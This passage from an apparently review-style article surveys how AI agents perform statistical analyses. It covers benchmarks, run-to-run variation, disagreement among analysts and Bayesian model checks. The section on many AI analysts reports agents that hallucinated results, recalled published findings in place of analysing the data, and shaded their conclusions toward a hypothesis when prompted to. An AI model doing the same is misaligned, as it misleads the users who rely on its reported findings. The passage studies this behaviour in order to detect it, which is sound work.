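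In another experiment, nine models read briefs from real papers and committed to a design before seeing any data. They then wrote code to apply their designs to simulated data that matched each paper's structure. Across 23 pairs of papers and data, the models recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced the models' designs with the reference design and its technical conventions, the rate rose to 51.5%.

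The choice of design therefore had a large effect, but nearly half of the cases still failed with the right design. Most of those failures appear to have happened because the code did not run. In the 66 combinations of model and paper where the code ran under both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% to 98.5% with the right design. The models had one attempt, a limit on reply length and only a few Python libraries. An agent that could run its code and fix errors would probably get many of the failed programs to work, but that would not correct a badly chosen design.

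In an earlier trial, all nine models produced code that ran on a regression-discontinuity task. But models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428, and someone comparing their results might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

This answer key calls for more caution than P-Bench's because Claude agents, supervised by the researchers, produced the reference designs and simulated data for the 23 pairs. The two Claude models also did best when given those designs. Among the other models, supplying the reference design still raised recovery from 9.3% to 39.4%, but on the two newest pairs only the Claude models improved.

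The scoring rules also changed after most of the results were in. Under successive versions, 56.1%, 33.1% and 15.5% of working programs were scored as failures. Zhang and colleagues disclose all of this, and the models ranked in the same order under the first and last versions. The finding that working code can give a wrong estimate still holds, but the exact rate depends heavily on the scoring.

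#### Questions with set answers

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of statistical knowledge with 404 questions on 18 topics, from confidence intervals to survival analysis. Many questions required the language model to choose and call one of 35 prepared statistical functions. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform, because both models date from 2025 and the software around a model greatly affected its score. On the 198 practical questions, the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.5% with the basic setup and 85.4% with CrewAI, a program that coordinates several agents.

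Language models also helped make the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the practical questions, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote their reference answers from computed results. People with statistical training reviewed the questions. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B both correctly answered an item taken from another source, Zhu and colleagues rewrote it, and mostly kept the new version only if at least one of the two models got it wrong. This reduces the chance that models succeed from memory, but it also makes the benchmark harder by design.

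A further 30 tasks, adapted from modelling competitions, have no set answers. Agents had to clean data, build models and write a report, which Gemini 3 Pro scored. The better of two agent programs, both running DeepSeek-V3, averaged 61.9 out of 100. Human raters gave it an average of 61.2, but they and Gemini agreed only moderately on individual reports. Gemini's scores are therefore reasonable as a rough average but unreliable for judging a single analysis.

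### Choosing what to estimate

A model can fit the data well and still predict the wrong thing. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines this problem in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare tasks, hotline staff deciding which reports to investigate need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody intervenes. But the records include many families that received help after an investigation.

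Take an invented group of families with a 40% risk of another report without help and a 10% risk with it. If staff investigated 80% of them in the past, the average in the records is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

A second group has a 25% risk, and staff never investigated it. A program trained on all the records would rank this group as riskier than the first, although the first needs help more. Its errors would be largest for the families that intervention helps most.

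One remedy is to train only on the cases without intervention:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Here Y(0) is the outcome without intervention, X is the information about the case, Y is the recorded outcome and T = 0 means nobody intervened. The equation holds only if, among cases with the same X, the decision to intervene was unrelated to what would have happened without intervention. Every kind of family must also include some cases without intervention.

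Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models for Python code in these settings, using seven versions of the prompt. They sent every request 30 times, which gave 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code used a suitable procedure. The older group includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The newer group is GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
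|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no hint | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Newer, no hint | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Older, setting described | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Newer, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The description that helped so much explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, without naming the target or a method. The newer models can evidently handle the problem but often don't do so unprompted. Their better results on employment may reflect familiarity with that data set, which is famous in research on cause and effect.

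It is debatable whether the failures without a hint count as errors, because those prompts never stated the target and code that predicts the recorded outcomes is a fair literal reading of the request. The newer models also often pointed out the problem. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses, they acknowledged it but wrote code that did not deal with it. Of those 86, 63 warned explicitly that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention, but someone who only ran the code would miss that warning.

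Claude Opus 4.8 judged each response against an answer key, which is a rule about acceptable procedures. One of the researchers checked 105 of the newer models' responses by hand and agreed with Opus's verdict on the code in 104, so the labels reliably reflect that rule.

Zhang and Coston read the code without running it, but running it would not have exposed this mistake, because the program would fit the recorded outcomes well. Agents that run code also choose wrong targets. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 210 business tasks at a simulated food-delivery company, with records of 81 million orders spread over 235 tables. The models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of the tasks and averaged 59.5.

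In one task, the agent has to forecast a dollar amount for May from records that end on 30 April. A forecast that repeats April's figure of $1.44 million is off by $1.41 million, because the amount depends on a rule about couriers' pay that the agent has to work out from the tables. The reference solution needed six of the 235 tables and scored 94.

Argo-Bench has an unusually good answer key because the simulator records facts that the agent cannot see, such as which couriers stole orders. Real databases lack such a record, and Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the published reference answers in one well-known database benchmark and 52.8% in another. Argo-Bench scores also depend on finding the right tables and making business decisions, so a failed task does not necessarily mean that the statistics were wrong.

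## Why does the same request give different results, and when is that an error?

Suppose an agent fits a choice model to the intercity trips and reports a value of time of £12 an hour. Someone who wants to reproduce that figure can repeat any of three things, and the causes of a mismatch depend on which one they repeat.

| What someone repeats | Example of a mismatch | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
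| Running the saved code on the same data | The code now returns £12.30 | Random draws, updated software, changed data files |
| Sending the same request to a new agent | The new agent reports £16 | A different specification or different data preparation |
| Fitting the specification that the report describes | The software returns £9 | Invented or miscopied numbers, or code that fitted something else |

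When saved code returns different numbers each time it runs, the differences are often harmless, because some methods use random draws. The bootstrap, for example, estimates a standard error by refitting the model to many random resamples of the data. With 200 resamples, the standard error is typically about 5% away from the value that unlimited resampling would give, and with 2,000 it is less than 2% away. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the output repeat exactly but doesn't make it more accurate. Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents on tasks from 54 published papers and found that they are already good at rerunning other people's code.

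If the described specification doesn't produce the reported numbers, either the numbers or the description is wrong. Re-estimating the model independently reveals the mismatch, as it did for every language model except o3 in the choice-modelling study.

Run-to-run variation, where the same request leads to a different analysis, is harder to judge because the new agent may have made either a mistake or a different choice that is just as reasonable.

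### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites studies in which the same prompt produced different answers, and different code, at a temperature of zero. At that setting, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the text should be the same each time.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order can change the totals even though the computer keeps more digits than in this example.

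*LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of the additions varies with batch size. To handle more traffic, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the graphics chip splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt may share a batch with three other requests in the morning and thirty in the afternoon.

The differences in the scores are tiny and usually don't change the output. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can put either one first, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that everything after the changed token can then diverge. In statistical code, that token might determine whether the model uses income or its logarithm.

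According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), setting a seed repeats the random draws used in sampling but doesn't remove the rounding differences. Removing those requires a server whose calculations don't depend on the batch. Server software has begun to offer this, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but the output can still change with the type of chip, how many chips are used, and the number format.

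Complete determinism would also have limited benefits. If a language model is almost equally likely to produce either of two specifications, a deterministic server will return the same one every time the user repeats the request, and the user won't learn about the other. A small change in wording could still produce a different answer.

### The same regression, 480 times

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured run-to-run variation on a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024, in one file per year. The task had five steps:

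1. Combine the 12 files.
2. Mark each record as a reappointment if the same person had held the same position at the same organisation before.
3. Calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year.
4. Regress that share on the organisation's number of appointments in the year.
5. Plot the result.

Six language models wrote Python code for this task at four temperatures, from 0 to 1. They received the steps either in a single prompt or in five successive prompts, and each combination ran ten times, for 480 attempts. Users cannot change GPT-5-mini's temperature, so all 80 of its attempts used the default of 1.

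#### Why five prompts completed less often than one

Splitting the task into five prompts lowered the share of attempts that finished. The model wrote five scripts, and each had to find and read the file that the previous one had saved, so a failure at one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 finished every attempt with the single prompt but none with the five prompts, because its second script always mishandled the file path. A single script can keep the data in memory and is more likely to use the same names throughout.

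This is weak evidence against working in steps, because the models could not run their code and correct it, as an agent could.

#### Why the slopes formed clusters

The finished code almost always produced files with the right columns and plausible values, but the numbers often differed from a human analyst's. They also differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. Agreement was lowest at the second and third steps, where the models marked and counted reappointments, while the regression itself caused fewer problems.

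Sorting matters because the code counts each of a person's records after the first as a reappointment. In an invented example, a woman is appointed to the same health board in 2014, 2017 and 2020. The 2017 and 2020 records are reappointments, but a script that sorts the years from latest to earliest would label the 2014 and 2017 records instead. The total is still two, but one reappointment has moved from 2020 to 2014, which changes the rate in both years.

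When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower. One possible reason, which Cui and Alexander do not discuss, is that the original files already marked 874 records as reappointments. Someone first appointed before 2013 would have that mark on their earliest record in the data. A script that recalculated the whole column would erase the mark, while one that only added marks would keep it.

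Missing values had a direct effect on the regression. About 1.5% of the records name no organisation. A script can drop them or treat "no organisation" as another organisation. The second option adds a row, as in this invented year:

| Organisation | Appointments | Share reappointed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 20 | 0.25 |
| C | 30 | 0.30 |
| D | 40 | 0.35 |
| None recorded | 5 | 0.60 |

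The slope is +0.005 without the last row, so larger organisations seem to reappoint more people, but it is −0.003 with that row included. Leaving the row out may not have been a deliberate choice by the language model, because pandas, the usual Python library for tables, leaves out rows with a missing group name unless the code tells it to keep them.

Choices like these have only a few options, so the results form clusters. For example, two choices with two options each allow at most four different slopes, no matter how many times the request is repeated.

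The slopes in the study differed in size and sign, but the conclusions differed less. Most runs, like the human analyst, found no statistically significant relationship, and only a few of the single-prompt runs had a t-statistic large enough to suggest one. If the true relationship had been closer to the threshold for significance, the same differences in preparation would have split the conclusions more evenly.

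### Human analysts disagree too

Run-to-run variation is harder to call an error because statisticians also sometimes disagree with one another. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same soccer data and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

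A larger study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had at least five analysts independently retest one claim from each of 100 published papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance. Inexperience does not seem to explain the differences, since researchers with long statistical experience also often reached different conclusions, according to *Same Data, Different Results*, the Max Planck Institute's summary of the study.

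Agents have now repeated part of that exercise. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 test one claim from each of 180 published studies. It analysed each study five times from scratch, with the paper and data but without the original code. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion. Among the 169 studies that produced a usable estimate, the conclusion matched the original in 80% and the effect size was very close in 24%.

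Human analysts had already retested 82 of these studies. Effect sizes in the comparison are in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

| Agreement with the original (82 studies) | Agents | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The agents' closer agreement does not mean they were better analysts, because they were told to test the claim using the paper they were given, while the human analysts were free to choose their own approach. Some of these papers may also have been in the language model's training data, although a separate test of its memory found little sign that this affected the results. However, the spread of the agents' five estimates followed a broadly similar pattern to the spread among human analysts, which suggests that some of the variation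 comes from the question and data, whoever does the analysis.

### 4,946 analyses and an AI auditor

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents thousands of times on three questions to see how much their conclusions varied. One was the soccer question. Another was whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, which the agents tested with data from a randomised trial. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely, which they tested with American election surveys.

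Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose everything else, including which records to exclude and which variables to control for. Fixing the quantity in advance matters because two analysts who estimate different quantities can report different numbers without disagreeing.

In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports whose results were all hallucinated. Others recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. Recalled findings are especially misleading in a study of repeated runs, because the agents might all report the same published number and their agreement would look like confirmation.

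The researchers therefore added an auditor, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read the full record of each session, including the code and its output, and checked the reported results against that output. It then scored the analysis on 13 aspects, such as whether the analysis estimated the right quantity and whether its conclusion followed from the numbers.

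Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Some runs failed because they estimated the wrong quantity or left out a measure of uncertainty, so not all failures were fabrications. The table shows the failure rate under a neutral prompt and under an order to find support for the hypothesis by any means.

| Language model | Neutral prompt | Support by any means | All five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
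| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

The auditor was Sonnet 4.5, the same language model as the analyst with the lowest failure rate. Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, but it may also have judged its own habits leniently. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent called the hypothesis supported when the effect pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the signs. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to evaluate such auditors.

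Even among the runs that passed, conclusions varied widely. On the television question, some acceptable analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one.

### How a user's opinion changes the result

Bertran and colleagues also varied the analyst's persona, the attitude that the prompt assigned to the agent. Runs with the most insistent persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 percentage points on the programming question. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

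These figures overstate what happens by accident, because the most insistent prompt told the agent to search widely for favourable specifications and added in capitals that it must achieve this goal. Agents given a persona that only believed or doubted the hypothesis reached similar conclusions to each other. Holtdirk and colleagues also found that attitude had little effect. Their agents reached the original conclusion in 82% of studies when told to expect the claim to hold and in 77% when told to be sceptical.

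A belief alone had a larger effect when agents tried many specifications before choosing one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents used an international survey to study whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph giving it a view for or against immigration, and asked it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 for its report.

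In the first round, the pro- and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the gap widened when they chose a final specification. In one instance, an agent from each group saw almost the same negative coefficient. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The final gap was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap among 42 human teams with known views on immigration.

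The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.008. Since there was no longer any effect to find, the agents' choices must have produced the remaining gap.

A prompt can also change the conclusion without changing the estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code tested a similar immigration hypothesis on the same kind of survey data. When it was prompted to select results that supported the hypothesis, its coefficients stayed much the same, but the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%.

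### A few choices can explain most of the disagreement

A data analysis involves dozens of decisions, but often only a few matter. Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents how trading volume in a large American stock fund changed from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both can be correct, because fewer shares can be worth more money when the price rises.

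This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25. The request did not specify which kind of volume to use, so the remedy was to clarify the request rather than improve the agents' statistical skill.

In the immigration experiment, the most important choice was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (those already living in a country) tended strongly to give negative effects, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to use flows.

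The results are less clear for the soccer data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agents with 19 scripts from the original human teams. It found 17 decisions that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and on which those analyses chose differently. The method of calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported.

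To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the estimated effect of skin tone is 0.30. A method that treats every pairing of a player and a referee as independent gives a standard error of 0.12, so the effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.01. But the same referee appears in many pairings, and allowing for this might raise the standard error to 0.17 and p to about 0.08. At the usual 0.05 threshold, two analysts with the same estimate would then disagree about whether there is an effect to report.

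In analyses held back for testing, the 17 decisions together predicted only about a quarter of the variation in verdicts, so much of the disagreement over soccer remains unexplained.

Readers could not have reconstructed all of these decisions from the final reports. Balaji and colleagues recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code from the agents' reports, and about 53% for the human teams. Comparing two reports is therefore a poor way to find out why their results differ, and comparing the code is better.

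### When is a difference an error?

When two analysts get different results from the same request, and both could state their choices openly and defend them, the difference shows how far the conclusion depends on a decision that the data can't settle. The difference is an error if one of the analyses contradicts the request, the facts about the data or its own description.

| Difference between two runs | How to treat it |
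|---|---|
| One measures volume in dollars, the other in shares | Two answers to an ambiguous request, so the user should say which is meant |
| One drops records without an organisation, the other keeps them | A choice, provided that the report mentions it |
| One leaves out a yearly file that the request included | An error |
| One treats a missing income as a very low income | An error |
| One ignores that the same referees appear many times | Usually an error, though experts may dispute the best correction |

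Some of the cases in the table have happened. A few of the models in Cui and Alexander's study left out files or misread the years, and the data preparation errors described earlier caused missing incomes to be treated as real values. Such mistakes can create clusters that look like those from reasonable choices, especially when a language model makes the same mistake in several runs.

A single run cannot show which kind of difference is present, because it returns only one estimate and there is nothing to compare it with. The estimate usually comes with a standard error, but this does not reflect how the estimate would change if another agent prepared the data. The accompanying report will probably be worded just as confidently whether the agent made a defensible choice or a mistake.

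Reviewing the report of an analysis can miss errors. In the study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and most of the human experts who checked a sample approved 78% of it, although the analyses reached opposing conclusions. The researchers take this as evidence that the disagreement came from sound analyses. That is probably true of much of it, but the reviewers saw only a structured summary of each specification, which would not show that income had been miscoded. The human experts also agreed only weakly about which analyses were sound, so the line between a choice and an error is uncertain.

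Repeating the request is a better start, because it reveals which decisions vary. If one run in five makes a different decision, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show it (0.8⁵), an 11% chance with ten runs, and a 1% chance with twenty. If the results form three clusters, the analyst can read one script from each and look for the decision that separates them. This is much less work than checking twenty scripts, though it can miss a difference because two decisions occasionally lead to the same estimate.

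The analyst can then specify that decision in the request and run it again. Bertran and colleagues tried something similar when they gave agents one human team's documented specification for the soccer analysis. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason, and their estimates clustered around the team's original result. The details the team had left out evidently made little difference. If the estimates had remained far apart, it would have been worth finding those details.

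### The case for reporting a distribution

Cui and Alexander recommend running any language model's analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and reporting how much the results vary. The main reason is that the choice of analysis can add more uncertainty than the sample does. In the immigration data, the central 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one interval would be far too sure of the answer.

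A distribution also makes selective reporting easier to detect. Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose a measure called the m-value, which describes how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If only 1% of analyses give a result as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. One human team reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03. Of the human analyses of this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' distribution. That distribution cost about $100 to produce.

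A result with a low m-value can still be right, because an analyst who thinks of something that others miss will also get a result in the tail. For example, adding business travel greatly improved the textbook model of the intercity trips, but the better specification would look unusual if most agents proposed the textbook model.

The distribution also depends on which models produce it. When Gao and Xiao's agents had to measure market efficiency, 87% of those running Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures and all of those running Claude Opus chose another. Changing the mix of models would therefore change the distribution even if the evidence stayed the same, so the share of runs that make a choice does not measure how likely that choice is to be right.

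Gao and Xiao try to avoid this problem by listing the choices instead of sampling them. One agent lists the possible decisions for a published study, and a second rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the selected combinations. Each specification counts once, regardless of how many agents would have picked it.

They applied this method to ten published papers. For one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, which is stronger support than the paper's own checks could provide. For another, 95% of the effects were in the published direction but only 3% were statistically significant, mostly because the validating agent required a stricter method for the standard errors. But the results can depend on the ratings. For a third paper, no specification was significant under the method that one language model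 selected, while 38% were under the method a second model preferred.

### What averaging can hide

Reporting the distribution of results is different from averaging them. Averaging one agent's 6.1% growth in dollar volume with another's 4.6% decline in shares gives growth of 0.75%, which measures the change in neither dollar volume nor shares. An average makes sense when the runs estimate the same quantity and differ only by small random errors.

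Averaging also leaves a shared mistake in place. Suppose the estimate from run i is

estimate_i = truth + b + e_i

where b is an error that every run makes and e_i is an error specific to that run. Averaging n independent runs shrinks the typical size of the second error by a factor of √n, but b stays the same. The average can therefore look very precise while being wrong.

Majority votes have a similar weakness. If each of five independent runs has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If a misunderstanding shared by all the runs reduces each one's chance to 30%, the majority will be right only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

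Holtdirk and colleagues found a repeated mistake of this kind. In nine runs, an agent did a rank test on five observations, got a rank sum of 15, and reported it as a z-score, although the corresponding z-score is only about 2. Converting the 15 to Cohen's d gave an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations, so the researchers noticed the error and removed the runs. A smaller error repeated just as often could have gone unnoticed and been included in the averages.

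Agreement across specifications can mislead for the same reason. For one paper that Gao and Xiao assessed, 91 of 192 valid specifications gave a significant effect in the published direction. But 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the action that was supposed to cause it, so their comparisons were probably biased.

Letting agents read one another's work does not solve the problem, because agreement reached by copying adds no independent evidence. In Gao and Xiao's study, written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same family of measures. Much of this convergence looked like copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

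Agents may also overlook the same methods from the start. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the stock-market data. None used a method based on relative changes, as 58% of human teams had, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this choice. But *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. How much agents overlook probably depends on the task.

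Using models from several companies reduces the risk of a shared mistake but does not remove it, as the regression-discontinuity test showed when two models gave the same wrong estimate. Researchers can also change the data so that the right answer is known. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two checks that make reasonable changes to the data or the analysis to test whether an agent can tell a real signal from noise. If every run still finds an effect after shuffling has removed it, their agreement on the original data is very weak evidence that the effect is real.

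## Which automatic checks catch the errors?

The weakest automatic check is whether the code runs and returns finite numbers of the right shape. Programmers write such checks as unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with a stated requirement. A check of this kind catches crashes and missing values, but it can't catch a statistical error in code that runs, because it examines only the form of the output. For example, replacing `Poisson` with `NegativeBinomial` in a model of counts changes the assumed spread of the counts, but both versions return the same number of finite estimates, so both pass, whichever one suits the data.

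In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well the standard checks of Bayesian statistics catch errors. They assembled 20 pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, covering 14 kinds of misspecification. Some faulty programs assumed a normal distribution for data with outliers, left out a variable, or assumed independent errors in a time series. Ten random data sets per pair gave 200 cases, and the faulty program ran in all of them. Unit tests detected none of the faults, while the best combination of checks detected 88%.

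A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the analyst sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Software such as Stan or NumPyro approximates the posterior with a sampler, an algorithm that draws thousands of parameter values from it.

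### A Poisson model on over-dispersed counts

The Poisson distribution is the usual first choice for counts, but it forces the variance to equal the mean, and over-dispersed counts vary more than that. Stan's *loo2 example* fits a Poisson model to real cockroach counts, finds that they are over-dispersed, and tries a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for the spread. In the *Roaches cross-validation case study*, the Poisson coefficients for the same data all look clearly different from zero, but the study warns against trusting them without checking.

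Suppose 100 flats have an average of 4 cockroaches each, with a variance of 20. A Poisson model assumes the variance equals the average, so it gives a standard error of √(4/100), or 0.2, for the average. The correct standard error is √(20/100), or about 0.45. The model's intervals are therefore less than half as wide as they should be, so chance differences can look like real effects.

#### Posterior predictive checks

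A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst picks a statistic T, such as the largest count, and finds u, the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. Then

p_T = min(u, 1 − u)

A value near zero means the model almost never produces data like the real data in that respect. Xu and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.01. The Poisson model of the flats gives roughly these results.

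| Statistic | Real counts | Typical range in simulated data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 | Passes |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 1.7 to 2.3 | Fails |
| Largest count | 22 | 8 to 12 | Fails |
| Number of zeros | 20 | 0 to 5 | Fails |

The mean passes the check, but it could hardly fail, because fitting a Poisson model matches the model's mean to the data's. Overall mode shares are equally uninformative for a multinomial logit with a full set of constants. For the intercity trips, rail's share among trips with no flight on offer would be a better statistic, because it could show that the logit's fixed proportions between modes don't hold.

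A check can fail because the model cannot produce the data or because the estimation is inaccurate, according to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), so a failed check does not show which problem occurred.

#### Held-out predictive density

The second check scores the model on observations that were not used in fitting:

lppd = (1/N) Σ_i log[(1/S) Σ_s p(y_i | θ_s)]

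Here N is the number of new observations, S is the number of posterior draws, and p(y_i | θ_s) is the probability of observation i under draw s. The result is much like an average log-likelihood, but computed on new data. Higher values are better.

A flat with 15 cockroaches has a probability of about 0.000015 under the Poisson model and 0.007 under a negative binomial with the right spread. The logarithms are −11.1 and −5.0. Averaged over many new flats, the scores are about −3.47 for the Poisson model and −2.50 for the negative binomial.

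The true distribution has the best expected score, but a score of −3.47 means little unless it is compared with another model's. Xu and colleagues flagged any program that scored more than 0.15 below the correct one, and the Poisson model falls short by much more than that.

#### R-hat and divergences

R-hat measures whether several runs of the sampler, called chains, have settled on the same distribution. In its basic form,

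R-hat = √[(n − 1)/n + V/W]

where n is the number of draws per chain, V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If two long chains each have a variance of 1 but average 0 and 1, V is 0.5 and R-hat is about 1.22. Xu and colleagues required a value below 1.05.

A divergence is a step at which the sampler's numerical approximation breaks down, usually because the posterior curves too sharply there. One faulty program in the benchmark had 104 divergences and an R-hat of 1.15. It described a hierarchical model, in which groups have their own parameters drawn from a common distribution, but the form it used gave the posterior a narrow funnel. The correct program described the same statistical model in a form the sampler could handle, so the error was in estimation, not specification.

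The Poisson model of the flats would pass both checks. Its posterior is simple, and the sampler would accurately estimate the wrong model.

#### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether the sampler recovers parameters that are known in advance. The analyst draws a parameter value θ_0 from the prior, simulates data with it, fits the model to those data and counts how many posterior draws fall below θ_0:

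r = Σ_s 1[θ_s < θ_0]

The term in brackets equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions, every rank from 0 to S should be equally common. If the posterior is too narrow, the rank of θ_0 will be near 0 or S too often.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the method as a test of the prior, likelihood and sampler together, and notes that evenly distributed ranks for each parameter don't guarantee a correct joint posterior. The method doesn't use the real data. The Poisson model would therefore pass, because its simulated counts would also come from a Poisson distribution.

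### How many errors the checks caught

Xu and colleagues tested the checks separately and together.

| Checks | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| R-hat and divergences | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density, against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive checks, R-hat and divergences | 62% | 2% |
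| Those three, plus density against a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| Those three, plus density against the best of a small library of models | 78% | 2% |
| Those three, plus density against the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged correct programs as often as faulty ones, and adding it to the combination of checks that caught 62% did not increase that share. It remains useful for finding mistakes in a sampler, but few of these faults were sampler mistakes.

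The 88% is an upper limit, since an analyst who had the correct program would not need the check. The realistic range is 62% to 78%, and even this may be optimistic because the researchers chose both the planted faults and the statistics for detecting them. The library also provides a useful comparison only if it contains a model that suits the data.

The checks caught nearly all the programs with a wrong distribution or a missing variable, but only 56% of those that ignored changing volatility and 26% of those with a wrong link function. The link function turns a linear score into a probability or a rate, and programs with the wrong one often still matched the averages and spreads being checked.

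False alarms would also be more common for models that are harder to sample from. Xu and colleagues left mixture models and small neural networks out of the main results because the sampler performed poorly even on the correct programs. Their benchmark contains no models of how people choose among several options, so the detection rates may not apply to the intercity data.

### Faults in programs written from scratch

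Because planted faults don't show how often language models make such mistakes themselves, Xu and colleagues asked nine models to write programs for nine kinds of task, five times each. The instructions described each task without hinting at the right distribution. Depending on the model, between 74% and 100% of the programs ran.

Of the programs that ran, 15% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were misspecified, as were 34% of GPT-5.1's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's. Unit tests caught none of the misspecified programs. The researchers had simulated the data, so they could judge each program against one known to be correct.

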